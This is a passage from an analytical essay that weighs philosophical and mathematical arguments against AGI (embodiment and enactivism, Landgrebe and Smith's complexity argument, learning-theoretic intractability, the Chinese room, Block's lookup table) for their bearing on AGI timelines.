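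Roli and his co-authors anticipated an objection based on deep learning, and replied that a network's designers still fix its space implicitly, through the data, the training set-up and the measure of success. For a language model, the first measure of success is how well it predicts text, which barely restricts what it can suggest doing with a coconut. If "implicitly" covers anything a trained network might later come up with, the objection doesn't refute the third premise, but the premise no longer implies any limit on what the network can do.

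AI researchers use a narrower notion of affordance. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), an affordance is a set of situations and actions that are likely to achieve an intended result. Picking up a block is an affordance when the robot's hand is beside the block, but not when the hand is across the room. Earlier work relied on hand-written programs in toy settings to specify when an intention had succeeded. The 2026 paper has a language model predict what an action will lead to, so this knowledge no longer has to be written by hand. An enactivist would object that these aren't real affordances, because the robot doesn't need the block for anything, but the robot can still pick up the block even if the objection is right.

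The 2022 paper also claims that mathematical insight isn't algorithmic. It cites Andrew Wiles, who described his work on Fermat's Last Theorem as stumbling around in dark rooms until he found each light switch. This claim is harder to defend as a prediction about results now that OpenAI's model has disproved the geometry conjecture in 2026. The authors could say, as they did about chess programs, that a machine can surprise us while only working through combinations, but then they would no longer be predicting which theorems machines will fail to prove.

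They acknowledge that perhaps nobody could distinguish a sophisticated imitation of agency from the real thing, in which case their argument might have no practical importance. They answer that their account explains more about organisms, including how organisms maintain and repair themselves. This is a good reason for a biologist to prefer the account, but it gives a forecaster no reason to expect a machine to fail. They also allow that engineers might one day escape the limits of algorithms by building robots from living cells. So even if the argument is correct, it excludes AGI only on digital computers, and a forecaster could still assign some probability to AGI arriving very late.

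### Choosing the problem

Jaeger's *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) relies more directly on agency. He argues that living systems manufacture themselves and can therefore set their own goals, which algorithms cannot do. The notes to an interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), connect this with relevance, describing the ability to judge which problem is worth solving as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI.

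This version doesn't depend on whether anyone can list the uses of a screwdriver, because a system that could describe them all might still have no reason to look for one. But people can supply the reason. If an owner tells an AI system to keep her shop profitable, a failing freezer becomes relevant even though she never mentioned freezers, because melted stock costs money. Jaeger would have to show that a system given an overall aim can't work out the smaller aims that serve it. His case is probably strongest where nobody can state the overall aim clearly, as when a scientist looks for a question worth ten years of work. Even then, teachers, colleagues and funders help choose the question.

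### Three claims about bodies

People who say that intelligence needs a body may mean that thinking partly consists in bodily activity, that a mind can develop only through a body, or only that some tasks require sensors and limbs. These claims have very different consequences for AGI timelines.

Enactivists usually hold that bodily activity is part of thinking. Rafiee and Sutton explain that seeing involves a practical grasp of how movement changes what we see, for example that things shift to the right when our eyes move left. On this view, a computer that receives recorded images isn't perceiving. A forecaster who defines AGI by the work it does can accept this and keep the same date, unless the lack of bodily activity makes the system fail at some of that work.

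Rafiee and Sutton give an example of how intelligence might need a living body, taken from a paper by Mariel Goddu, Alva Noë and Thompson. A system that has learned the regular sequence of a traffic light can predict the next colour, but it has nothing else to rely on when the light breaks. This is a fair worry about a model trained only on working lights, but a weaker one about a model trained on text, since people have written a lot about broken lights. Rafiee and Sutton also leave open whether a software agent with tools could count as embodied. If it could, the need for a body needn't delay AGI.

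The developmental claim is that a mind has to grow up with a body, even if it could later do without one. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people build abstract concepts from bodily experience, as when we talk of grasping an idea. Bakshi (2026), a practising lawyer, applies this in *What General Intelligence Requires* to robots that run on vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements. These models learn from real robot movements, but they first get concepts such as "cup" and "gently" largely from text and images on the internet. Bakshi calls this a developmental inversion, because a child handles cups before she can talk about them.

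Evidence about how children learn doesn't rule out learning in another order. In a workshop discussion recorded in *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022), the psychologist Linda Smith observed that language can compensate substantially for what blind children miss. Another participant pointed out that we can reason about the causes of things we could never interact with. Arthur Glenberg, a psychologist who defends embodied accounts of language, suggested that we do this by analogy with things we can interact with. If so, the analogies depend on someone having had that physical experience, but a machine might still learn them from text.

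Even if the developmental claim is true of machines, it implies that AGI would take longer, not that it is impossible. Developers would have to give a system enough bodily experience, which could take years if it had to happen in real time. But they could train many robots at once and pool the results, and might be able to do some of the training in simulation. They would also need to succeed only once, since they could copy the trained system onto computers without bodies, which nobody can do with a child.

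The third claim, that some tasks, such as unblocking a sink, require sensors and limbs, is obviously true, but it doesn't imply that the body must be alive. It affects a timeline only if the forecaster defines AGI to include physical work as well as cognitive work. In that case, the forecaster must also estimate when good enough robots will exist.

### Two papers on embodiment

In *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, a paper from a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argue that AGI cannot emerge without embodiment. They use "embodiment" to mean sensing and moving in an environment, which can be virtual. A simulated body would therefore satisfy them, but it wouldn't satisfy an enactivist who thinks the body has to keep itself alive.

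One of their arguments is that people want general-purpose robots, and a robot can't plan a route without knowing whether it will fit under a beam or fall through a floor. They also argue that language gives only a partial interpretation of reality, and that any explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat eventually depends on people having safely eaten similar ones. But this only shows that somebody has to have eaten the bananas. Others can learn from that person's experience, as most of us learned which mushrooms are deadly without trying them.

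The rest of their case is about what would convince people. There is no agreed test for AGI, and Tan and Jaiswal think most discerning researchers won't believe in it until an AI system has controlled a robot in uncontrolled, real-world conditions for an extended period. They may well be right, but then researchers might not agree that AGI has arrived until some time after it has. They also cite the poor common sense of language models as evidence, but they had the models of 2023 in mind.

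Bakshi is more cautious, although he too thinks AGI requires much more than larger models. He proposes 23 requirements, including embodiment. He finds good evidence that human concepts depend on bodily experience, but thinks it doesn't support the strong claim that nothing without a body could be generally intelligent. He defends the moderate claim that bodily experience provides cognitive structures that training on language alone cannot. That leaves open whether images, video or recordings of robots could provide them, and whether general intelligence needs them at all. The only example of general intelligence we have to study has a body. Bakshi concedes that his case for requiring embodiment is weaker than his case for some of the other requirements.

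He does offer a test, predicting that no single advance will improve a model's scores on robot tasks and on formal reasoning in proportion within one generation. One model that gained on both, with the gains within a factor of two of each other and no special training for either, would prove him wrong. The test would give useful evidence about whether the two abilities improve together, but less about whether reasoning needs a body, because a bodiless system that became brilliant at mathematics and still couldn't handle a cup would confirm his prediction.

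### Could something else do the body's job?

A functionalist will say that a body contributes to intelligence through its effects, such as supplying information or making some options feel urgent, and that a system that gets the same effects another way isn't missing anything. Bakshi cites patients studied by the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who could still reason logically but decided badly because they had lost access to the bodily signals that normally guide decisions. A functionalist can accept this evidence, because it shows that human decisions depend on such signals but not that the signals have to come from a living body.

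*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) presents the functionalist case fairly before rejecting it. If you read that it will rain and you know what umbrellas are for, you take one. A language model can make the same inference. It has never felt rain, but you hadn't felt that day's rain either when you decided to take the umbrella.

They reply that drawing the right inference isn't the same as acting. Reaching for a bicycle is an action, whereas being blown towards it by the wind is something that happens to you. They say that to act, a system must produce and maintain itself, have norms that arise from doing so, and regulate its interactions with its surroundings according to those norms. The bacterium meets all three conditions. A language model doesn't produce itself or generate its own norms, and it only partly meets the third condition because a person usually starts and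 steers the exchange.

This is an objection about status, and they seem content to leave it there. They acknowledge that machines now hold open-ended conversations, which critics such as Dreyfus and Varela had thought machines could not do. They also criticise people who dismiss language models as mere statistics, because this obscures what the models can do. They call such a model an "interlocutor automaton", a library that talks. Two years later, *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) still denies that language models have true linguistic agency. It adds that people must therefore do more to keep a conversation meaningful. This burdens the user but hardly limits what the person and the model can do together.

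Other researchers treat the missing conditions as things to build. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) takes three conditions from an enactive account of language and restates them as properties that engineers can design and inspect. An agent must have a body whose state changes what it can perceive and do, it must take part in conversations that others also help to regulate, and its continued existence must be at risk. The paper classifies some existing artificial systems as meeting all three.

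Whether this answers the objection depends on the version of enactivism. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes a range of views, from those on which autonomy requires a metabolism to softer ones that allow artificial forms of self-maintenance. On a softer view, giving a machine needs of its own is an engineering problem, and a forecaster who thinks AGI requires it can try to estimate how long it will take. An enactivist who insists on metabolism will reply that a program which deletes itself when a counter reaches zero is only simulating a risk that its programmer invented. That is a reasonable description of the program, but the enactivist would still have to name a task that it will fail at because the risk isn't real.

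## Can a computer match a system as complex as the brain?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued that no computer will ever deal with new situations as well as people do, and that the obstacle is mathematical. Landgrebe runs an AI software company, and Smith is a philosopher (not Brian Cantwell Smith, who wrote about judgment and reckoning). If they are right, a forecaster should put all of her probability on AGI never arriving.

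They don't claim that the mind contains anything non-physical. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, describe their position as a version of strict materialism. Their argument concerns which physical systems people can write equations for, and it goes roughly like this:

1. To build an AGI, engineers would have to emulate the system that produces human intelligence.
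2. That system, a human organism in its surroundings, is complex.
3. Nobody can model a complex system well enough to emulate it.
4. Computers can only run mathematical models.
5. So no computer will ever be an AGI.

For Landgrebe and Smith, a complex system has seven features, which Simon (2023) lists in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*. The system gains and loses parts over time. The parts do different jobs, and these jobs can change. All four fundamental physical forces play a role, outside energy keeps the system from settling down, and the boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps moving. The system is also chaotic, so small differences at the start can become large ones later. Finally, it is non-ergodic, which Landgrebe and Smith treat as the formal core of their argument. The weather and the stock market are complex in this sense. Most machines are what Landgrebe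 and Smith call logic systems, whose behaviour engineers can predict from equations.

### Two kinds of average

Suppose 6,000 people each roll a die once, and another person rolls a die 6,000 times. Both sets of rolls will average about 3.5. A process is ergodic when the average along one long history equals the average over all possible histories, as it does here. For a quantity X that changes with time t, the condition is:

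lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side is the average along one history as the period T gets longer, and E[X] is the average over all histories. The process is non-ergodic if the left side never settles on a value, or can settle on one other than E[X].

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. A player stakes everything she has on each toss of a fair coin. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, because ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05. But a typical player gets about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That works out at √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, so she loses about 5% each time. If everyone starts with 100 pounds, the results are:

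| Rounds played | Average over all players (pounds) | Typical player (pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110.25 | 90 |
| 10 | 163 | 59 |
| 100 | about 13,150 | 0.52 |

A few very lucky players end up with nearly all the money. After 100 rounds only about 14% of players have more than they started with.

So an average can be a very poor guide to what happens to one person over time. But a computer can do the calculation above, and it can also work out that the player should stake only a quarter of her wealth each time, so that the typical player gains about 0.6% a round.

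Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which they think lack the regular patterns that mathematics can capture. But lacking patterns and being non-ergodic are different properties. A sack might hold coins of two kinds, half with two heads and half with two tails. If you draw one coin and toss it forever, you get only heads or only tails, while the average across the sack is half heads. This process is non-ergodic, yet you can predict every later toss from the first. Nobody can predict the next toss of a fair coin, even though that process is ergodic. The argument works only if the world keeps changing in ways that can't be predicted from the past.

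### When the world changes after training

The link to machine learning is the difference between empirical risk and true risk. Suppose a bank trains a program to flag fraudulent payments, then tests it on n payments that it kept out of the training. The empirical risk is:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

In this formula f is the program, xᵢ is a payment, yᵢ is the correct verdict and ℓ is the loss, which we can set at 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The empirical risk is then simply the share of mistakes in the test. What the bank wants to know is the true risk, the expected loss on payments still to come:

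R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where (x, y) comes from the distribution D

If the test payments are a random sample from D, the empirical risk is probably close to the true risk. With 10,000 payments, the chance that the two differ by more than two percentage points is less than one in a thousand.

This guarantee no longer holds when the fraudsters change their methods. The new payments come from a different distribution, so the program's error rate, which was 3%, could now be anything. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human behaviour and its surroundings are always changing in this way. Because people keep doing new kinds of things, they argue, no sample from the past is ever adequate.

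They are right that there is no guarantee, but that only means the error might be large. It might also stay at 3% if the new frauds resemble the old ones in the features the program uses, and the bank can retrain the program as new cases come in. Somebody has to measure the drop in performance in each case, because the mathematics can't be used to predict it.

Landgrebe and Smith expect tests built from constantly renewed, unseen material to show that machines can't cope with sequences of text that were absent from their training. Taken literally, this is already false, since almost any long question is a new sequence and language models answer many of them well. A more charitable reading, that machines can't cope with new kinds of situation, is worth testing. Landgrebe and Smith also argue that leaked questions have inflated benchmark scores, but they accept that this doesn't prove their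 thesis.

### How do people cope?

A person also has only a finite past to draw on, made up of her own experience and whatever evolution has built into her. If her surroundings keep changing in ways that no sample captures, she has no guarantee of coping either, but she often does. Landgrebe and Smith agree that she does, and define intelligence as responding well to non-ergodic processes without preparation.

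That names the ability but doesn't explain it. The point about risk concerns how far anyone can predict future data from past data. It applies to nerve cells as much as to silicon, so it can't explain why brains succeed where machines must fail. Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, asks whether people are supposed to have some mysterious, vitalistic ability that no AI could have. As materialists, Landgrebe and Smith have to say no. They can say that the brain copes through physical processes that nobody is able to model. But then the whole argument depends on the claim that nobody can model those processes, and the changing surroundings add nothing to it.

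Perhaps people don't cope with complex systems very well. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, points out that nobody can tell whether it will be raining on a particular street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so we pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the market. People don't cope if coping means doing as well as someone with accurate models of the weather and the market. If it means getting by with rules of thumb, Simon sees no reason why a computer would need accurate models to do the same.

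The book's two authors agreed that the coping argument was flawed as Simon stated it, but replied that it was his argument, not theirs. Still, their 2026 paper contrasts brains that cope with machines that can't, which raises the same question about what coping means.

### Does an AGI have to copy us?

The definition of AGI in Landgrebe and Smith's book doesn't require emulation. Under that definition, quoted in an anonymous review for the blog Astral Codex Ten, *Your Book Review* (2023), a system is an AGI if it can deal with the problems of the human world about as adequately as people do, by whatever means. So the premise that engineers must emulate the human system needs an argument.

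In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024) says that a machine simulates a child's multiplication if it gives the same answers, and emulates it only if it also goes through the same steps. A pocket calculator simulates the multiplication without emulating it. Rapaport adds that because people's abilities vary, an AGI only has to fall somewhere within the human range and doesn't have to reproduce any particular brain.

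Landgrebe and Smith reply, in effect, that intelligence needs the whole system. They point to neurological disease and intoxication, where a partial fault is enough to disturb a person's thinking. Like the evidence from Damasio's patients, this shows what a human brain needs, but a different kind of system might not need the same things, just as an electric car doesn't need the spark plugs that a petrol car does.

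Simon makes a related argument by comparing minds to hurricanes. Nobody can predict exactly where a given storm will come ashore, but meteorologists can build model storms that behave as hurricanes generally do. Likewise, engineers might be able to build something with human-level intelligence even if they can't copy a particular person. Simon also compares this with the SP-1200, an early drum machine that musicians used to make music even though it couldn't reproduce the tiny variations in a human drummer's timing.

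Rapaport mainly objects that Landgrebe and Smith demand a perfect model when an imperfect one might do. They have answered that their argument doesn't depend on perfection, and that nobody can model, at any level of exactness, even a foraging parrot that masters a new situation at the first attempt. They have a point about perfection, since their book allows a model to be inaccurate in ways that don't matter for its purpose. But this means they have more to prove, because they must show that every model anyone could build will be inaccurate in ways that do matter for the work of an AGI.

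In *Why machines do not understand*, an earlier reply to another critic, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) said that a machine could at best emulate the mind partially, as a weather forecast does the weather. Forecasts are still useful, and a partial emulation of human abilities might be enough to run a laboratory or a shop, depending on which abilities the work requires.

### What kind of impossibility?

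Landgrebe and Smith say that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons, and compare it with a perpetual motion machine. There are impossibility proofs about computers, such as Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith's book contains no proof of this kind. It mostly shows that nobody knows how to model complex systems with existing mathematics. In arguing that nobody ever could, Landgrebe and Smith rely partly on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, whom they cite as ruling out the necessary revolution in mathematics. Rapaport suspects that people would have said much the same about physics before Newton and Leibniz invented the calculus.

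The argument also risks being circular. At one point the book describes complex systems as those that nobody can model well enough for reliable use in technology. By that definition, we would have to know that nobody can model the brain this well before we could call it complex. Defining complexity by the list of seven features avoids this problem, but then someone has to show that a system with those features can never be modelled well enough.

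Simon accepts that most complex systems cannot be solved exactly, but he doubts that good approximations are always out of reach. Mathematicians have no general formula for the paths of three bodies that attract one another, yet NASA hit an asteroid about 160 metres across, 7 million miles away, and changed its course. He grants that a brain is much harder to approximate, because its parts and its interactions with the world keep changing.

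The book also argues more directly that anything that runs on a computer is a process in a logic system, and so can only model a logic system. Simon replies that this confuses a model with what it models. A flat paper map, for example, can show mountains. He adds that software can itself have some of the seven features. The training of a neural network, for instance, can get stuck in different places depending on where it starts, which makes it non-ergodic. The authors have answered that a program can mimic some of a complex system's behaviour without being such a system. That may well be true, but a forecaster needs to know only whether the mimicry is good enough.

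The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* provides some of the best evidence for pessimism. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped all the connections between them, yet the Astral Codex Ten reviewer notes that nobody can model its behaviour. This should lower hopes of reaching AGI soon by copying a human brain cell by cell. It is much weaker evidence against other routes, because engineers built programs that hold conversations without first modelling the worm's behaviour.

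In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith wrote that they do not think the human mind can create mathematics that captures complex systems as a whole, even with the help of the optimisation algorithms that produce language models. This is a conjecture about what people will manage to do. It may be correct, but a forecaster can reasonably give it a probability well below 100%.

### Networks that can approximate anything

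Some defenders of AGI appeal to the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko proved a version of it in 1989, as did Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. It says that a neural network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as you like, if the network is large enough and the inputs stay within a closed and bounded region. More exactly, for any such function f, region K and tolerance ε, there is a network g with:

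g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b) and ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ < ε for every x in K

The matrices A and C and the list b contain the network's adjustable numbers. The function σ acts on each hidden unit separately and can be any continuous function that isn't a polynomial. If intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to responses, it seems to follow that some network could behave intelligently.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem guarantees that such a network exists, not that training on finite data will find it. They are right, so the theorem can't establish that AGI is coming. In the second edition of their book, they add that much of human intelligence is unconscious practical know-how, for which no training data could exist. That seems too strong, because robots can record their own movements and learn from the results.

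Landgrebe and Smith also answer that the theorem covers only fixed functions on bounded regions, whereas in a complex world the right response keeps changing. But a fixed function can give changing responses if its input includes the recent past. If the bank used the rule "look hardest at whatever the last hundred frauds had in common", the same rule could flag gift cards one month and fake invoices the next. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that no rule of this sort, however elaborate, could keep up as well as a person does. They concede that networks have the capacity to represent what is needed, so the dispute becomes whether anyone can train them to do it.

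### Simulating the physics

Another reply to Landgrebe and Smith starts from physics. The Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine (a simple idealised computer) can compute anything a person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger claim, the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. An ordinary Turing machine can't do this for quantum systems in the strict sense Deutsch intended, so he described a universal quantum computer that could.

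A brain is a finite physical system. Quantum mechanics says that an isolated system changes over a time t according to:

U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ)

H, the Hamiltonian, describes the system's energy and so determines how it behaves. ħ is a constant of nature. Given H and a brain's initial state, a quantum computer could therefore calculate what the brain does next. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer cites the principle as one reason to consider the question of machine intelligence open.

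Landgrebe and Smith point out that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. Their better answer is that nobody will ever be able to measure a brain's starting state or write down the Hamiltonian, H, for the whole system, because a brain contains roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. This seems decisive against any plan to reach AGI by simulating a particular brain particle by particle.

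But it also changes their claim. They now say only that nobody can obtain a complex system's equations and starting conditions, not that its behaviour would be uncomputable if someone knew them. They accept that simulation may be possible in principle. So the impossibility they claim is practical, and it applies to an approach that few AI developers are taking.

They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single history and couldn't predict an open environment. But a brain can't predict an open environment either, and if the simulation received sights and sounds from the real world and responded just as the original would, it would cope just as well.

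### A theorem about learning

Iris van Rooij and colleagues defend a related conclusion in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), and they do offer a proof. They suppose that human thinking is a form of computation, so they allow that a program with human-like intelligence could exist. But they argue that nobody could find one by machine learning in a feasible amount of time.

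The theorem concerns an imaginary engineer working in ideal conditions. She can sample human behaviour without error, as pairs of situations and responses, and use any learning method she likes. She must produce a program, below a certain size, whose responses to new situations are human-like noticeably more often than chance. If some method could always do this efficiently, then by the theorem efficient randomised methods would exist for every problem in NP, a large class that includes many scheduling and routing puzzles. "Efficiently" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no such methods exist for the hardest problems in NP, so they would have to conclude that the engineer's task is intractable.

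*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), a reply by Michael Guerzhoy, argues that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about how the pairs of situations and responses are distributed. The proof covers distributions in general, but the engineer has to learn only from human behaviour, which may have structure that makes it much easier to learn. Guerzhoy thinks a repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for how any actual learning system favours some patterns over others, since that bias might happen to suit human behaviour.

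This objection seems right. A problem can be intractable in general but manageable in the cases people care about. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is a standard hard problem, but we can still solve some versions of it, as Rapaport remarks in his criticism of Landgrebe and Smith. To prove that human behaviour is one of the hard cases, someone would first have to describe it precisely enough to reason about mathematically, and nobody can currently do that.

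## Can capability come without understanding or experience?

When critics say that computers can't understand or feel anything, forecasters usually reply that a system can do something without understanding it or having any experience of doing it. Philosophers use "experience" to mean the felt side of mental life, such as how coffee tastes to the person drinking it. Several of the best-known arguments against machine minds are compatible with this reply, and some depend on it.

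### Turing and the sonnet

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question of whether machines can think was too unclear to discuss. He replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes.

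The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written the sonnet. Turing answered that, on the most extreme form of this view, you could be sure that a machine thinks only by being the machine. He added that you would also have to be another person to be sure that they think, but we normally just assume, politely, that everyone does.

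Turing then imagined an oral examination on the sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine says it wouldn't scan. The machine agrees that "a winter's day" would scan, but says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that people mean a typical winter's day. Teachers use this kind of questioning to find out whether a student has understood something or only memorised it, and Turing thought Jefferson would probably accept it as a test for a machine too.

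Turing's comparison with other people is the weaker part of his argument. You have reasons besides what your neighbour says to think that she is conscious, since she has the same kind of brain and body as you. A computer doesn't, so you can doubt that it is conscious without being a solipsist. But Turing also accepted that consciousness is mysterious, and doubted only that anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question. That is enough for a forecaster, because a machine could pass the oral examination whether or not it experienced anything.

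Turing noticed one way in which a lack of conscious experience might limit a machine's abilities. People had told him that machines would never fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream, and he suspected that many such claims were the argument from consciousness in disguise. He thought the inability to enjoy strawberries mattered mainly because it would contribute to other disabilities, such as being unable to befriend a person the way another person could. This seems plausible for friendship but much less obvious for mathematics or accounting.

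### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, was responding to claims about a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about simple stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. If you ask whether he ate the hamburger, the program can answer that he didn't, although the story never says so. Some AI researchers concluded that such a program literally understands stories.

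Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined doing the program's job in Chinese. He sits in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing. The people outside call them a script, a story and some questions, but to him they are only shapes. He uses a set of rules in English to work out which shapes to send out in response to which others. The rules are so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he still doesn't understand any Chinese. Since he is doing everything a computer running the program would do, Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

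Searle grants the machine full human performance from the start because he wants to show that even the right program, giving the right answers, would not produce understanding. If the room made mistakes, a defender of AI could blame the program and promise a better one.

The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the paper, understands Chinese. Searle responds by imagining that he memorises the rules and does all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This response is less decisive than he thinks, because a system inside Searle might do something that he doesn't, just as a person's stomach digests food by a process she may know nothing about. But Searle is right that his critics can't just assume the system understands because its answers are good,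 since that is the point in dispute.

Forecasters don't have to settle the dispute over Searle's Chinese room, because anyone who uses the argument to predict that a machine will fail has to add a premise that Searle didn't supply. He regarded the brain as a machine that thinks, and said that another machine with the same causal powers would think too. He denied only that a program could supply those powers by itself.

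### Intelligence as output

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out an argument for superintelligence that was meant to survive this dispute. To support its first step, that there will be human-level AI, he reasoned as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Within centuries, people will be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.
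3. Such an emulation would be human-level AI.
4. So there will be human-level AI, unless something like a war or a decision to stop prevents it.

Chalmers sorted the critics by the step they reject. The philosopher J. R. Lucas, the physicist Roger Penrose and Dreyfus all held that humans can think in ways that certain kinds of machine can't. Chalmers replied that AI needn't be a conventional computer, or a computer at all. If the brain relies on unusual quantum processes, as Penrose believes, engineers could in principle build something that relies on them too.

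Searle and the philosopher Ned Block reject the third step because they think an emulation might have no mind. Chalmers disagrees, but for this argument he stipulates that he is measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave, where behaviour means physical outputs. He justifies this by arguing that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious or "truly" intelligent.

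The stipulation makes his conclusion weaker. He gives up any claim that the system would have a mind and keeps only the claim about what it would produce. He also doesn't win the argument by definition, because the stipulation doesn't support the other steps. Somebody still has to show that people can build a system with those outputs, which Landgrebe and Smith deny.

Chalmers separately addresses the doubt that intelligence is a single, measurable thing. He replaces it with two abilities, G, which might be programming, and H, which is something people care about, such as scientific reasoning. His argument then needs three assumptions: systems with more G are correspondingly better at building systems with G, people can build a system with more G than they have themselves, and enough extra G brings extra H. None of these requires a general quantity of intelligence. But Chalmers warns that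 abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines, and that G is more plausibly linked to doing science than to being happy.

He also raises an objection that he can't set aside by stipulation. If something non-physical, such as consciousness, affects what the brain does, and no machine can reproduce the effect, then human-level AI might be impossible even when we measure it by behaviour. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence for this strong form of it. He adds that even if consciousness helps to cause behaviour, there is little reason to think that only consciousness could play that part. In 2010 he put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

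### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued that there is more to intelligence than behaviour. He imagined a team of programmers listing every conversation, up to an hour long, in which one party's replies are sensible, and storing the list in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. After the judge's second sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine always replies sensibly, but Block said that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of all its replies, including any jokes, in advance.

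Few people who hear of this machine think it is intelligent, but its list would be impossibly long. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, strings of 100 words, each of which takes less than a minute to say. Many of these strings are gibberish, but the list can't leave them all out, because the judge may type gibberish and the machine has to be ready for it. Block discussed an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ for the number of hour-long conversations.

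He pointed out two ways to economise. The machine could store a single reply to each thing the judge might say, instead of every sensible conversation, and it could use Basic English, which has only 850 words. If the judge supplies half of the 100 words, the numbers are:

| Version of the machine | Entries needed |
|---|---|
| All strings of 100 words, 10,000-word vocabulary | 10⁴⁰⁰ |
| One reply to each sequence of 50 words from the judge | 10²⁰⁰ |
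| The same in Basic English | about 10¹⁴⁶ |

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could build even the smallest of these from ordinary matter. Block replied that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. He also suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, in which case the tapes could fit inside a human head. Even if he is right, forecasters are asking about machines that people could build.

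The size of the table matters more to her than the verdict on the toaster. A language model with a trillion (10¹²) adjustable numbers has nowhere near enough room to store 10¹⁴⁶ replies. If it answers sensibly over a wide range of new conversations, it must be working out most of its answers in some way, so a machine can't get broad conversational ability just by storing answers. Working out answers doesn't show that the machine understands them, though, since the man in the Chinese room also works his out.

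Block also suggested a more practical machine, which would combine a small store of replies with a bag of tricks. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA had imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code, mainly by picking out words such as "father" and replying with a stock phrase. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. People taking a long test also get bored and stop listening, so a machine that only had to match them could give many poor replies and still pass. This is a good reason not to date AGI by a machine's success in a short conversation, but it is a weaker objection to a test based on a month of varied work, where stock phrases would soon stop helping.

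McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that Block's machine is as stupid as it looks. If cognitive scientists ever produce a working computer model of a mind, one could in principle convert it automatically into a table with the same replies, so nobody would have to invent them. McDermott concludes that we should grant the table whatever mental states we would have granted the model. One could object that all the thinking took place while the table was being made, much as musicians play when a concert is recorded and not when the recording is heard. The table would give the same answers whether or not this objection is right.

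### Is a calculator really adding?

Another argument concerns logic and mathematics, not feeling. The philosopher James Ross devised it, and Edward Feser (2013) has defended it, giving a short version that he admits is greatly oversimplified. It goes roughly like this:

1. When a person adds or draws a logical inference, there is a definite fact about which operation she is carrying out.
2. The physical facts about a process never settle which operation it is carrying out.
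3. So formal thinking is not a physical process.

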